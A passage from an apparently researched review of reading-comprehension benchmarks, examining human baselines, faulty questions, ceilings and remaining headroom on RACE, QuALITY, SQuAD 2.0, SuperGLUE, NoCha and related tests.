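The high-school passages in RACE do not appear hard to read. A standard readability formula, which estimates the years of schooling a reader needs, gives about 7 years for them and about 10 for the original Guardian paragraphs. Yet the students answered only 82.2% of the high-school RACE questions correctly, compared with 94.4% of the questions on the Guardian paragraphs. Berzak and colleagues concluded that people fall short of 100% on RACE mainly because of poor questions.

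That conclusion is well supported for the laboratory readers, but the exact split is uncertain. Only 216 of the laboratory questions came from RACE, so the margin of error on 84.7% is about ±5 points, without accounting for which 12 students were chosen. The 4 points left over for real difficulty could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 9. The high-school passages in RACE are also longer, averaging 354 words compared with fewer than 140 for the OneStopQA paragraphs, so both readers and judges had more chances to miss something.

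Faulty questions explain only part of online workers' errors. On OneStopQA, which has few faulty questions, accuracy was 14.6 points higher in the laboratory than online. Few of the online workers can have answered at random, since only 2.2% of their answers were the option with no support in the text. Many may have read too quickly, or the students tested in the laboratory may have been better readers.

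A later experiment shows that even supervised readers can score only about 81% on OneStopQA. In the experiment, reported in *Fine-Grained Prediction of Reading Comprehension from Eye Movements* (2024), 360 adult native speakers read while researchers recorded their eye movements. Those who read each paragraph before seeing the question answered 81.2% correctly, and those who saw the question first answered 86.9%. Participants could not return to the paragraph when choosing an answer, according to *Decoding Open-Ended Information Seeking Goals from Eye Movements in Reading* (2025). The students in the 2020 study had the passage in front of them and scored 95.3%. Memory probably explains some of the difference, but someone reading a table of human baselines could easily mistake its effect for question difficulty.

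### Low scores on checked questions

If invalid questions are the main reason for low human scores on RACE, removing them should raise those scores. In *PALRACE*, Zou, Zhang and colleagues (2021) selected 800 high-school questions from the RACE test set. Two graduate students of English literature corrected the passages, confirmed that each gold answer was right, and kept only questions that a reader could not easily guess without the passage. Twenty-five people then answered each question and averaged 77.9%, below the 82.2% that Berzak's students scored on unchecked high-school questions.

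The test conditions may explain the low score. In *Human attention during goal-directed reading comprehension relies on task optimization* (Zou, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the readers were Chinese university students with good English. They had up to two minutes per passage, but their pay fell the longer they took. They finished in 42 seconds on average, reading 457 words a minute, nearly twice the normal speed of native readers. When 20 native speakers answered 96 of the same questions, they read even faster and had similar accuracy, so the students' English was probably not the main problem. Haste, which the pay scheme encouraged, is a more likely cause.

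Results on the checked questions are also some of the better evidence that parts of RACE are demanding. Readers scored 71.2% on questions that required an inference and between 77.8% and 80.0% on the other five types. Invalid questions and general carelessness do not easily explain this gap of at least 6 points, because all the questions had passed the same check and the readers came from the same pool. However, careless readers might lose more on inference questions than on others. Repeating the test without the time pressure would show whether the gap persists.

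RoBERTa-large, a 2019 language model, answered 88.75% of the checked questions correctly after training on RACE. In experiments by Berzak and colleagues, the same type of model scored 81.3% on the whole high-school half. The comparison is rough because the 800 questions also differ from the rest in type, but the rise of about 7 points is what one would expect if faulty questions had lowered the model's score too.

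### Models that scored above the ceiling

Several systems have exceeded the 88.8% ceiling, which should be very hard to do by reading alone. The first did so before Berzak and colleagues published their estimate. *ALBERT* (2019) reports 89.4% on the RACE test set for a combination of several models. *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension with Single-choice Decision and Transfer Learning* (2020) reports 90.7% for a single model and 91.4% for a combination, and *Transfer Learning Enhanced Single-choice Decision for Multi-choice Question Answering* (2024) also reports a best result of 91.4%.

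Chance could explain some of the excess. The ceiling for RACE is based on 648 questions, which gives it a margin of roughly ±2 points, and the highest model score is 2.6 points above it. But the results for the two halves suggest that invalid questions also contribute. HyperAI's leaderboard *Reading Comprehension On Race* lists a 2019 system called Megatron-BERT at 93.1% on the middle-school questions, below the ceiling of 94.7%. It lists the same system at 90.0% on the high-school questions, 3.6 points above the ceiling, and judges had found many invalid questions in that half.

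The ceiling may be too low, because many of the questions that the judges rejected may have one best answer that a more patient reader would find. If so, the models were reading correctly, and people on RACE have lost more marks to haste or real difficulty than Berzak and colleagues thought.

Alternatively, the models may have learned which answer examiners tend to prefer when two are equally defensible, since they trained on nearly 88,000 questions from the same kinds of exam. RoBERTa answered 47.1% of RACE questions correctly without seeing the passage, so the questions and options contain some clues. To reach 91.4%, a model that made no mistakes on valid questions would need to get 53% of the invalid ones right, compared with the 39% that the formula allows. If it missed 3% of the valid questions, it would need 66%. A model could plausibly gain that much from knowing the examiners' preferences.

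People can also benefit from knowing what sort of answer the key will contain. The researchers who built DROP scored 96.4 F1 on it, yet Vendrow and colleagues rejected at least 16% of the DROP questions they checked. The two groups looked at different samples, and Vendrow and colleagues applied a strict standard, but knowing what the key was like presumably helped DROP's builders.

To decide between the two explanations, researchers could start with the 648 RACE questions that already have validity judgements and score a model separately on the ones the judges rejected. A high score would fit either explanation, so a panel of careful readers would then have to answer the same questions without seeing the key, citing evidence from the passage. If the panel agrees on the gold answer, the ceiling was too low. If the panel stays divided and the model still picks the gold answer, the model has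 probably learned from the key.

*Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) treats the high accuracy of large language models as evidence that test questions can be answered from the text provided. This reasoning would provide a further check on the disputed questions in RACE, but only if the models had not seen them before, which is difficult to ensure because Lai and colleagues collected the questions from public websites. Researchers could avoid this problem by testing people instead. They could give careful readers several hundred RACE questions for practice, show them the gold answers, and then test them on new questions. If practice raised their scores mainly on the disputed questions, the answer key would contain patterns that readers can learn.

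## Are the questions that people find hard also hard for machines?

Machines are somewhat more likely to get a question wrong if people also get it wrong, but on reading tests this link is weak. A human score is therefore a poor guide to which questions in a dataset a machine will get wrong.

### Questions that people could not answer in 45 seconds

Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021), in *QuALITY*, used people's failures to pick out hard questions. Their benchmark has 6,737 multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science fiction stories and magazine articles, which average about 5,000 tokens. Freelance writers read each text in full and wrote questions with four options. Two groups of crowdworkers then answered them:

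1. Five people answered each question against the clock. They saw the question and options first, then had 40 seconds to skim the text or search it for keywords, and finally had 5 seconds to choose.
2. Three to five others read the whole text without a time limit. They answered the questions and judged whether each one was clear and had a single best answer.

The researchers kept a question if most of the unhurried readers judged it clear and a majority agreed on the answer. They labelled it hard if most of the timed readers got it wrong, as they did on half of the questions. At a normal speed of about 240 words a minute, a person reads only 160 words in 40 seconds, so the timed readers mostly had to search the text.

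For the human baseline, three new people answered each of 367 questions and the majority decided. These are the results, in per cent:

| | Easy | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human baseline | 97.0 | 89.1 | 93.5 |
| Best model in 2021 | about 64 | 46.1 | 55.4 |
| The same model without the text | about 48 | 38.2 | 43.3 |

The model's scores on easy questions can be calculated from its other scores, given that 1,044 of the 2,128 test questions are hard. A variant of the model scored slightly higher on the hard questions, at 46.7%.

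Other people scored about 8 points lower on the questions that timed readers missed than on the rest, and the model scored about 18 points lower. The human difference has a margin of error of about ±5 points, so it is probably real. The easy and hard labels are rough, because each depends on the answers of only five timed readers. A question that timed readers in general would get right 60% of the time would still be labeled hard about a third of the time. With more timed readers per question, the differences between easy and hard questions would probably be larger.

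It is less clear why people and the model agreed. The best models of 2021 could take in only a few hundred words, so Pang and colleagues used a search program to pick out sentences resembling the question, up to 300 words in total. The model therefore had much the same handicap as the timed readers, and both would fail when the relevant part of the text was hard to find. When the researchers instead picked sentences resembling the correct answer, the best accuracy rose to 78.3% on the development set. For some of the hard questions, the relevant text may therefore be hard to find but not especially hard to understand. Later models can take in the whole text at once, and the next section covers their scores.

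Guessing also contributed to the gap between easy and hard questions. Without any text, the model still scored about 10 points higher on the easy ones, more than half the gap it showed with the text. Timed readers can guess too, so a question whose answer looked obvious was likely to be labeled easy. Faulty questions probably matter less, since individual readers judged 92.8% of the hard questions and 95.1% of the easy ones clear and answerable.

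### Difficulty as the gap between people and machines

In *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Difficult?*, Sugawara, Nangia and colleagues (2022) measured difficulty as human accuracy minus the mean accuracy of eight models, so a question was difficult if people could answer it but machines could not.

A question's difficulty can be defined as the gap between human and model accuracy, which is very different from a low human score. If people get a question right 95% of the time and models 50% of the time, the gap is 45 points and the question counts as difficult. If people also get it right only 50% of the time, the gap is zero and the question doesn't count as difficult. This definition suits researchers who want questions that expose weaknesses in machines, but finding out whether people and machines struggle with the same questions requires looking at the two scores separately.

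Crowdworkers wrote 4,340 multiple-choice questions for the study, 620 on passages from each of seven sources. Five other workers answered each question. The researchers used two of the answers to check the question and a majority vote of the other three to measure human accuracy. The table covers the questions on which both checkers agreed with the writer, about two-thirds of the total.

| Source of the passages | People (%) | Models (%) | Gap (points) |
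|---|---|---|---|
| MCTest (children's stories) | 95.8 | 74.7 | 21.1 |
| RACE (school exams) | 94.9 | 76.1 | 18.8 |
| Wikipedia, science | 94.4 | 78.6 | 15.8 |
| ReClor (graduate admission exams) | 93.2 | 78.5 | 14.8 |
| Project Gutenberg (fiction) | 90.3 | 78.4 | 11.9 |
| Wikipedia, arts | 91.5 | 80.2 | 11.2 |
| Slate (magazine articles) | 91.8 | 80.8 | 11.0 |

The gap between people and models was largest on the children's stories, because people did best on them and the models did worst, although Sugawara and colleagues had expected difficult passages to produce difficult questions. They considered the variation between sources small, and the order in the middle of the table is not reliable. But with about 400 questions per source, the 10-point difference between the children's stories and the magazine articles is probably too large to be chance.

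Other properties of the passages barely predicted the gap. On a scale from −1 to 1, where values near 0 mean two quantities are unrelated, the gap's correlation was 0.01 with passage length and −0.08 with a standard readability grade. Using human accuracy alone as the measure of difficulty gave similar results. Length and readability probably mattered so little because the writers were told to ask challenging questions, which they could do even about a simple story.

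The type of reasoning a question required mattered more, but only for the models of that time. The researchers classified 980 questions by hand and found that questions about numbers, places and times, and logical arguments were more common where the gap between human and machine accuracy was large. When they measured difficulty by human accuracy alone, no type was significantly harder than the others.

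### Questions written to fool a model

Half of the questions in the study came from writers who were trying to write questions that a model called UnifiedQA would get wrong. The model answered each question as soon as the writer submitted it, and the writer earned an extra dollar if the answer was wrong. After three failed attempts, the writer could submit a question even if the model answered it correctly.

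The gap between people and models was 21.5 points on these questions, compared with 8.8 on the ordinary ones. People's accuracy was only slightly lower, at 92.0% compared with 94.0%, but the models' average fell from 85.2% to 70.5%. That average covers eight models and excludes UnifiedQA, whose accuracy fell from 75.9% to 29.0%.

The other models lost about 15 points and UnifiedQA lost 47, so roughly two-thirds of the added difficulty was specific to UnifiedQA, the model the writers were trying to fool. Writers also tended to reuse a few kinds of question that worked, such as "how many" questions and general ones like "which of the following is correct?". A large gap between people and machines on such a dataset partly reflects how the researchers collected it, and may exaggerate the gap on ordinary questions.

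### Answering without the passage

A question may also be easy for a machine for reasons unrelated to reading. Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, trained models on altered versions of five benchmarks. In one version they replaced the passages with unrelated or random text, and in the other they shuffled the questions.

In the Children's Book Test, a program is given 20 sentences from a story and fills a gap in the next one. One model filled in 55.7% of the missing verbs without the 20 sentences and 52.5% with them. A person might find the long passage demanding, but this model did not need it. On SQuAD, by contrast, a model scored 79.1 F1 with both passage and question, 14.8 without the question and 4.0 without the passage. Kaushik and Lipton recommended that researchers always report these partial scores. A high score without the passage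 shows that the full score is weak evidence of reading, though it doesn't prove that the model ignores the passage when it has one.

Berzak and colleagues compared how well people and the language model RoBERTa could guess the answers to RACE questions without the passage. Online participants guessed 39.3% correctly, compared with 47.1% for RoBERTa, which had trained on that task. Both guessed correctly on 18% of the questions, almost exactly what one would expect if their successes were unrelated (0.471 × 0.393 = 18.5%).

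People and RoBERTa would have shared about 26% of the questions if people had recognised some answers from clues in the wording, RoBERTa had used all the same clues and more, and both had otherwise guessed at random. On OneStopQA, the overlap was 12%, which is again what unrelated guessing would produce.

People and RoBERTa therefore seem to have used different clues. On OneStopQA, people were more drawn to wrong options that sounded plausible from general knowledge, whereas RoBERTa had probably learned patterns from thousands of exam questions. Dataset creators who remove the questions that people can guess may leave in most of those that a machine can guess.

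### Wrong answers

When they had the passage, people and RoBERTa made similar kinds of mistakes. These are the shares of answers that went to each type of wrong option in OneStopQA:

| Wrong option | Online readers (%) | RoBERTa (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Misreads the crucial part of the paragraph | 10.3 | 8.9 |
| Draws on a different part | 6.8 | 3.0 |
| Has no support in the text | 2.2 | 2.1 |

Berzak and colleagues took the order shared by people and RoBERTa as a sign of deeper parallels between human and machine reading. However, they had designed the first type of wrong answer to be the most tempting and the last to be the least, so any reasonably competent reader might produce this order. The shared order also doesn't show that people and RoBERTa got the same questions wrong.

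A more recent paper, *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, compared the probabilities that 18 language models gave to each option with the share of test-takers who chose it. Even after the researchers adjusted each model's confidence to match people's as closely as possible, only a few very large models matched people's choices significantly better than a simple rule that treats all wrong options as equally tempting, and they did so on only one set of reading questions.

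*Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (2025) reported somewhat more positive results, with moderate correlations between the probabilities models assigned to wrong options and how often students chose them. The correlations were about as strong for small models as for large ones. These results are compatible with the earlier finding, because a model can rank the wrong options roughly as students do and still give inaccurate estimates of how many students will choose each one.

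### Comparing difficulty question by question

The most direct test is to rank the same questions by difficulty for people and for machines and compare the rankings. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, did this with exam questions whose difficulty had been measured in trials with real students.

To measure difficulty for machines, they treated 21 language models as if they were a class of students. They used the Rasch model, a standard formula in educational testing, which gives the probability of a correct answer as

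1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − β)),

where θ is the ability of the test-taker and β is the difficulty of the question. If the two are equal, the probability is 50%. The researchers estimated β for each question from the models' right and wrong answers, and then calculated the rank correlation with human difficulty. A rank correlation of 1 means that the two orders are identical, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

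| | Cambridge reading exams | SAT reading and writing |
|---|---|---|
| Number of questions | 793 | 1,338 |
| Rank correlation | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| All questions: share that at least about 90% of models got right | 35.6% | 45.5% |
| Hardest third for people: share that at least about 90% of models got right | 22.1% | 25.5% |
| Easiest third for people: share that most models got wrong | 0.4% | 0.0% |

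The difficulty of a question for people correlates positively but weakly with its difficulty for machines. On the Cambridge exams, 22% of the questions that people found hardest were solved by nearly all models, compared with (by calculation) about 42% of the rest. Hardly any questions were easy for people but too hard for most models.

The correlations may understate the true relationship. Questions that nearly every model gets right are about equally easy for machines, so there is little difference in machine difficulty to compare with human difficulty. For the SAT, human difficulty was available only as easy, medium or hard. The 21 models also varied greatly in accuracy, from 40% for Llama 2 7B to 96% for GPT-5 on the Cambridge questions. GPT-5 missed only about 33 of the 793 questions, too few to show much about which questions are difficult for it.

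A model's confidence is a finer measure, because it varies even among questions that the model answers correctly. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* correlated the probability that each model gave to the correct answer with the share of test-takers who chose it. The correlations were highest on Cambridge questions for intermediate learners of English, ranging from 0.32 to 0.56 across models. Squaring these figures shows that a model's confidence accounted for 10% to 31% of the variation in human difficulty. Correlations on reading questions from American school tests were weaker and differed between grades. The models were also much more similar to one another than to people, so averaging over more models would probably not predict human difficulty much better.

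Reading may still be one of the subjects where people and machines agree most about which questions are hard. The same study found lower correlations for most history and economics questions, including a few negative ones. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) found only weak positive correlations on the science questions of the ARC benchmark, and mostly no correlation or a negative one on MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects. A reading test gives everyone the necessary information, so success depends less on what a person or model already knows than it does in the other subjects.

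Researchers have also asked models directly how hard a question would be for students. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, the models' estimates had an average correlation with real difficulty of about 0.3 on both reading tests, no better than the correlation based on the models' own mistakes, though GPT-4.1 reached 0.49 on both. *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models for Estimating the Reading Comprehension Question Difficulty* (2025) found that OpenAI's models followed the general trend but underestimated how extreme the easiest and hardest questions were. Such estimates may help a teacher sort questions roughly, but they can't replace testing the questions on students.

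### Solving time as a measure of difficulty

When everyone answers two questions correctly, accuracy cannot show which is harder, but the time people take may. Many recent language models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and researchers can count the tokens in that reasoning as a rough equivalent of thinking time.

*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) compared people and models on arithmetic. People took longer on the harder version in all eight comparisons of problem types, six of them statistically significant, and the models' token counts also rose with the difficulty of the calculations. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) used questions about the best explanation for a set of facts. People's response times correlated at 0.67 with question length, so the researchers removed the effect of length before comparing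 people with models. A clear relationship remained for GPT-OSS-120B.

Neither study used a reading-comprehension benchmark. Length would be an even bigger problem there, because people may spend most of their time on the passage. Sugawara and colleagues timed workers on the passage and question together. Workers took slightly longer on questions that people often got wrong, with a correlation of −0.16 between time and accuracy, but time was almost unrelated to the human–machine gap. Timing the question separately from the passage would better test whether people and machines slow down on the same questions.

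### Should difficulty decide what a test contains?

In *To Test Machine Comprehension, Start by Defining Comprehension*, Dunietz, Burnham and colleagues (2020) argued that researchers should not choose questions for their difficulty. Reading tests are supposed to lead to useful systems, such as a program that reads patients' histories to find candidates for a medical trial. That program has to identify what happened to a patient, in what order and why, whether or not people find questions about these things difficult.

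They also argue that a test based on human difficulty will not reveal when a machine lacks some of the understanding that people find obvious. Question writers rarely ask about things that seem obvious to them, and exams for pupils have little reason to include questions that every pupil would get right.

For stories, Dunietz and colleagues proposed systematically asking where things are, when events happen, what causes them and why characters act as they do. They wrote 201 such questions about two stories from RACE. In one story, a man gets a lift home from a driver by pretending to guide him to a hotel. One question is how the man's directions turned out, and the correct answer is that they led where the man wanted to go.

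Two colleagues of the researchers averaged 96% on these questions. XLNet, a 2019 language model, scored 37%, although it had scored 81.75% on RACE itself. Random guessing would have given 15%. When the researchers asked for each piece of information in at least two ways and counted it only if every answer was right, the colleagues' score fell to 93% and XLNet's to 20%.

The pilot is good evidence that a model could do well on an exam and still miss things that people find easy, but it covered only two stories. The researchers also wrote the wrong options as traps, by slightly changing the correct answer or reusing words from the passage, so some of XLNet's drop may come from the wrong options and not from what the questions were about. Adding similar traps to the original RACE questions would show how much of the drop they explain.

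Li and colleagues found almost no questions that were easy for people but that most models in 2025 got wrong. This does not settle the worry, because their questions came from exams, which leave out the obvious. To find out whether current models still have such gaps, researchers would have to test them on questions like those in the pilot.

The best argument for considering difficulty is that a benchmark has to separate better systems from worse ones, and questions that every system answers correctly cannot do this. People's failures can help to find more demanding questions, as in QuALITY. But the need for difficult questions doesn't answer the objection about missing content. Researchers could address both concerns by first deciding what a system needs to understand and then adding questions on each topic until some systems fail. For the second step, difficulty for current machines would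 be a better guide than difficulty for people, because the two are only weakly related.

Sugawara, Stenetorp and Aizawa (2021), in *Benchmarking Machine Reading Comprehension*, similarly argued for starting with content. They wanted tests to check whether a system forms a coherent picture of the situation in a text, using questions it cannot answer by a shortcut. In one example, a princess climbs out of a tower while her mother is asleep, and the question is what would have happened if her mother had been awake. Most people would find this easy, but the passage does not state the answer.

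## How much room for improvement does a human baseline show?

A human baseline shows how far a machine trails a particular group of people. The machine's headroom can be much larger, because those people may have fallen well short of the highest achievable score. Machines have passed the human baseline on several reading benchmarks and still had room to improve.

### Three distances on SQuAD 2.0

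To put a number on headroom, researchers can subtract the machine's score from the human baseline, from the ceiling or from 100%. On SQuAD 2.0 the results, in F1 points, are very different:

| | Launch, May 2018 | June 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Best machine score | 66.3 | 93.2 |
| Distance to the human baseline (89.5) | 23.2 | −3.8 |
| Distance to the ceiling | unknown, perhaps about 30 | unknown, perhaps 1 to 3 |
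| Distance to 100 | 33.7 | 6.8 |

Calculating the remaining headroom requires an estimate of how many points a perfect reader would lose to faulty questions. Rajpurkar and colleagues did not publish one for SQuAD 2.0, but they inspected 100 of the questions labelled unanswerable and found that 7 had an answer in the passage. A perfect reader would give that answer and score zero on the question. Since 49% of the test questions are labelled unanswerable, this fault alone would lower a perfect reader's score by about 3.4 points (0.07 × 49), from 100 to roughly 96.6.

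The answerable half probably lowers the ceiling further, because good readers mark different boundaries for the same answer. On SQuAD 1.1, where every question is answerable, the best system on Stanford's leaderboard scored 95.7 F1. If a perfect reader did about as well on the answerable half of SQuAD 2.0, the ceiling would be 94.4 (0.51 × 95.7 + 0.49 × 93). These figures are rough, since the sample of 100 questions alone leaves a margin of about ±2.5 points on the ceiling.

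At launch, the human baseline probably understated the headroom by several points. By 2021 the best system scored above the baseline, so the gap between them no longer measured headroom, but the system could probably still gain a point or so. The distance to 100% overstated the headroom on both dates because it includes points that better reading couldn't earn.

The gap between machines and people closed in less than ten months. Google's BERT, a language model first trained on large amounts of ordinary text, reached 83.1 F1 in November 2018. On 20 March 2019, an ensemble built on BERT scored 89.474, against 89.452 for people, a lead equal to about two questions out of 8,862. In July 2019, Facebook's RoBERTa became the first single model on the leaderboard to pass the human F1.

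Progress then slowed. The best ensemble score reached 92.2 in September 2019 and took another 21 months to rise one point, to 93.2 in June 2021. No system on the leaderboard had beaten that score as of May 2024. A ceiling just above these scores would explain the slowdown, but so would a loss of interest among researchers. Interest does seem to have fallen, as the leaderboard lists only six entries dated after 2021.

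### How SuperGLUE used the gap to select tasks

Wang and colleagues chose the tasks in SuperGLUE partly by the gap between human and machine performance. They designed it as a successor to GLUE, an earlier collection of language tasks on which the best model had passed the human baseline by mid-2019. The new tasks had to be beyond current systems but solvable by most college-educated English speakers. They asked other researchers for proposals and received about 30. After removing those with unsuitable licences or formats, they ran a BERT model and collected a human baseline on the rest, then dropped tasks that were too hard for people or too easy for BERT.

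Some of the rejected tasks show how much this rule depends on the quality of the human baseline:

| Rejected task | People | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| PAWS-Wiki (do two sentences mean the same?) | 84 | 91.9 |
| Quora Insincere Questions | 66.7 | 67.2 |
| Query Well-Formedness | 88.4 | 82.3 |
| GAP (whom does a pronoun refer to?) | 94.9 | 91.0 |

On the Quora task, people and BERT both scored about 67 F1, so BERT's headroom could have been anywhere from almost nothing to 33 points. Wang and colleagues had difficulty training annotators for this task, and acknowledged that their human baselines were conservative and depended on clear instructions and the workers' effort. With better instructions, people might have scored higher and the task might have qualified. Excluding tasks with a small gap was still a sensible way to find ones where progress would be visible, but it could not show that BERT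 had no room to improve on the excluded tasks.

A rule like this also tends to exaggerate the gaps on the tasks that remain. For most tasks on which Wang and colleagues measured human performance themselves, people answered only 100 questions, so luck could move the human score by several points. Tasks on which luck raised the human score were more likely to pass.

The human baseline averaged 89.8 across the eight selected tasks, 18.3 points above the best machine baseline of 71.5. Wang and colleagues expected the gaps to be hard to close.

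### How a model overtook the SuperGLUE baseline

Models took about 20 months to pass the human baseline on the SuperGLUE benchmark. *DeBERTa* (2020), the paper on a Microsoft language model of that name, reports that a single version of the model scored 89.9 on 29 December 2020, against 89.8 for people. An ensemble of DeBERTa models led the leaderboard on 6 January 2021 with 90.3.

The AI Index (2021), an annual report on AI, cautioned that a higher average did not mean that machines had outscored people on every task, and the scores by task support this. For tasks with two measures, the table gives their average, as SuperGLUE does.

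| Task | People | Best baseline, 2019 | DeBERTa ensemble, January 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes/no questions on a passage) | 89.0 | 79.0 | 90.4 |
| MultiRC (questions on several sentences) | 66.9 | 47.1 | 76.0 |
| ReCoRD (gaps in news summaries) | 91.5 | 71.7 | 94.3 |
| CB (how committed is a speaker to a claim?) | 97.4 | 87.6 | 96.7 |
| COPA (cause and effect) | 100 | 73.8 | 98.4 |
| RTE (does one text imply another?) | 93.6 | 79.0 | 93.2 |
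| WiC (word meanings) | 80.0 | 69.5 | 77.5 |
| WSC (pronouns) | 100 | 64.3 | 95.9 |
| Average | 89.8 | 71.5 | 90.3 |

DeBERTa scored higher than people on the three reading-comprehension tasks and lower on the other five. Some of those five differences are small enough that they could be due to chance. On COPA, for instance, people answered all 100 sampled questions correctly, but a group whose true accuracy was 98% would do that about one time in eight.

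DeBERTa overtook the human baseline on SuperGLUE largely because of MultiRC, where it led by 9.1 points. Without that task, people would have kept a small lead, 93.1 to 92.3. If SuperGLUE had used MultiRC's other human score, 88.1 F1 instead of 81.8, the human average would have been about 90.2. The single DeBERTa model would then have scored below people, and the ensemble barely above them.

*How not to Lie with a Benchmark* (2021) recalculated the SuperGLUE leaderboard with a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together and takes a root, so that a weak result on one task counts for more. People regained the lead, 88.7 to 87.6, but only because the recalculation also included two diagnostic tests that SuperGLUE leaves out of its average. On the eight tasks alone, the geometric mean is 89.1 for people and 89.9 for the DeBERTa ensemble. The ranking therefore depends on which tests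 are averaged, and neither average measures how much a machine could still improve.

### Why the average person is not the upper limit

People and machines often miss different questions, so a machine can match the average person's score and still miss many questions that a person could answer. Bajgar, Kadlec and Kleindienst (2016) showed this in *Embracing data abundance* using the Children's Book Test, whose gap-filling questions each have ten options. The existing human baseline was 81.6% both for named entities, such as characters' names, and for common nouns.

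BookTest is a training set of 14 million questions similar to those in the Children's Book Test, more than 60 times as many as in the original training set. An ensemble of models trained on it scored 78.4% on named entities and 83.7% on common nouns. The common-noun score was 2.1 points above the human baseline, which suggested that this part of the task was finished.

The researchers took 50 named-entity questions and 50 common-noun questions that the ensemble had answered wrongly. Ten colleagues, none of them native English speakers, each answered a different portion. They had unlimited time and knew that a machine had failed on these questions. They correctly answered 66% of the named-entity questions and 82% of the common-noun questions.

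These figures can be used to calculate how often either the ensemble or a person would be right. The ensemble missed 16.3% of the common-noun questions in the test set. If people can answer 82% of those, the combined accuracy is 83.7 + 0.82 × 16.3 = 97.1%. The same calculation for named entities gives 78.4 + 0.66 × 21.6 = 92.7%. Bajgar and colleagues reported the results as over 96% and over 92%, and concluded that the test was still worth using.

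On common nouns, a machine that had passed the human baseline by 2 points therefore still had about 13 points of headroom. The sample was small, but the headroom would be more than 11 points even at the lower end of the margin of error. A few of the correct answers were probably lucky guesses, which makes the estimate slightly too high. But only one person tried each question, and a second reader might have solved some that the first missed, which would raise the estimate.

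The result also casts doubt on the baseline of 81.6%. If people can solve most of the questions that a good machine gets wrong, they might score higher overall, and Bajgar and colleagues suggested that the original human scores might be too low. But people may also fail some questions that the machine gets right, which would keep their average down however carefully they read. The same ten colleagues would have had to answer an ordinary sample of questions as well to separate these explanations.

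A more recent test shows an even wider gap between the average person and the best that people can do. When Artificial Analysis (2025), a benchmarking firm, tested its questions about long documents on people, individuals typically got 40% to 60% right at the first attempt. But for each question, at least one tester found the correct answer, and testers who saw the correct answers mostly agreed with them. A machine that scored 60% would match the better testers and could still gain up to 40 points. The firm revised or discarded questions that failed its checks, so this result applies only to the finished test.

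Once a machine has passed the average person, the human–machine gap no longer helps to estimate headroom, but an inexpensive method that Bajgar and colleagues used still does. Researchers give careful readers a sample of the questions that the machine gets wrong. If the readers mostly find the gold answer, the machine can still improve. If they can't, or if they agree on a different answer, the remaining errors probably come from flaws in the benchmark.

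### Where the benchmarks stand

The table includes three benchmarks from earlier sections and two that test comprehension of whole books. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (Karpinska, Thai and colleagues, 2024) introduced *NoCha*, in which a reader judges claims about a novel as true or false. In *PRELUDE* (Yu, Chung and colleagues, 2025), a reader judges whether an invented backstory for a character is consistent with the book.

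| Benchmark | Human baseline | Machine at launch | Latest reliable machine score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 89.5 F1 | 66.3 F1 (2018) | 93.2 F1 (June 2021); 161 of 164 on a cleaned sample (early 2025) |
| DROP | 96.4 F1 | 47.0 F1 (2019) | 209 of 209 on a cleaned sample (early 2025) |
| QuALITY | 93.5% | 55.4% (2021) | no reliable current score |
| NoCha | 97.4% of single claims | 55.8% of pairs (June 2024) | 67.4% of pairs (February 2025) |
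| PRELUDE | 81.7 (F1 over labels) | 65.1 (August 2025) | 65.1 (August 2025) |

Every machine score in the table is more than a year old, and developers have released much stronger models since, so the remaining gaps are probably smaller than those shown.

SQuAD 2.0 and DROP can no longer measure progress among leading models. Vendrow and colleagues cleaned samples of both benchmarks by removing the faulty questions they found and correcting a few wrong gold answers. Against the original SQuAD 2.0 answers, the 24 language models they tested got an average of 56 out of 250 questions wrong, an apparent headroom of 22 points. After cleaning, the average was 10 errors in 164 questions, or 6%. Faulty questions had accounted for 82% of the errors on SQuAD 2.0 and 77% on DROP. The best models missed 3 of the cleaned SQuAD 2.0 questions, and OpenAI's o1 missed none of the cleaned DROP questions.

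On a cleaned benchmark the ceiling is close to 100%, so headroom is the share of questions the machine gets wrong and can be measured without a human baseline. But the cleaning probably favored the machines slightly, because an ambiguous question stayed in the sample if every model happened to give the gold answer.

Their study also shows why a high average score doesn't rule out a serious weakness. Some questions name two events from a passage and ask which happened second. Gemini 1.5 Pro and two other models nearly always named the first event. When the researchers generated more questions of this form, each of the three models got over 85% of them wrong. In a benchmark with few such questions, this error would barely lower a model's score, and readers of the leaderboard could easily attribute the lost marks to faulty gold answers.

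The 38-point gap between human and machine scores on QuALITY dates from 2021 and would be misleading as a measure of current headroom, because later models can take in each text whole. OpenAI's o3 scored 100% on a different fiction test with 128,000 tokens of text, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 achieves near-perfect performance on long context benchmark*. That makes a much higher score on QuALITY likely, but it can't substitute for one, because the questions are different and the fiction test has no human baseline.

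### What the gap on NoCha measures

NoCha has the largest gap in the table apart from the outdated one for QuALITY. It consists of 1,001 pairs of claims about 67 novels that average 127,000 tokens. People who had read the books wrote the pairs, each made up of a true claim and a slightly different false one. In an example on NoCha's website, from the novel *The Tainted Cup*, one claim is that a character fails to work out which portal a certain key opens, and the other is that she succeeds. The first is true because the key is really a cure for poisoning, so there is no portal to find.

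A machine earns credit only if it judges both claims in a pair correctly, so random guessing scores 25%. The human baseline is scored on single claims. Six new readers, one for each of six books, judged 152 claims and agreed with the gold answer on 148 of them, or 97.4%. Subtracting the machine's 55.8% on pairs from the readers' 97.4% on single claims mixes two measures.

Scoring by pairs instead of single claims makes little difference to the human score but can make a larger one to the machine's. If the 152 claims formed 76 complete pairs, four errors would make people fail between two and four pairs, for a score between 94.7% and 97.4%. GPT-4o, the best model at launch, failed on 44.2% of pairs, but it may have judged one of the two claims correctly in many of them, so its accuracy on single claims could have been as high as 77.9%. The gap between people and GPT-4o was thus 39 to 42 points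 on pairs, but might have been only about 20 points on single claims.

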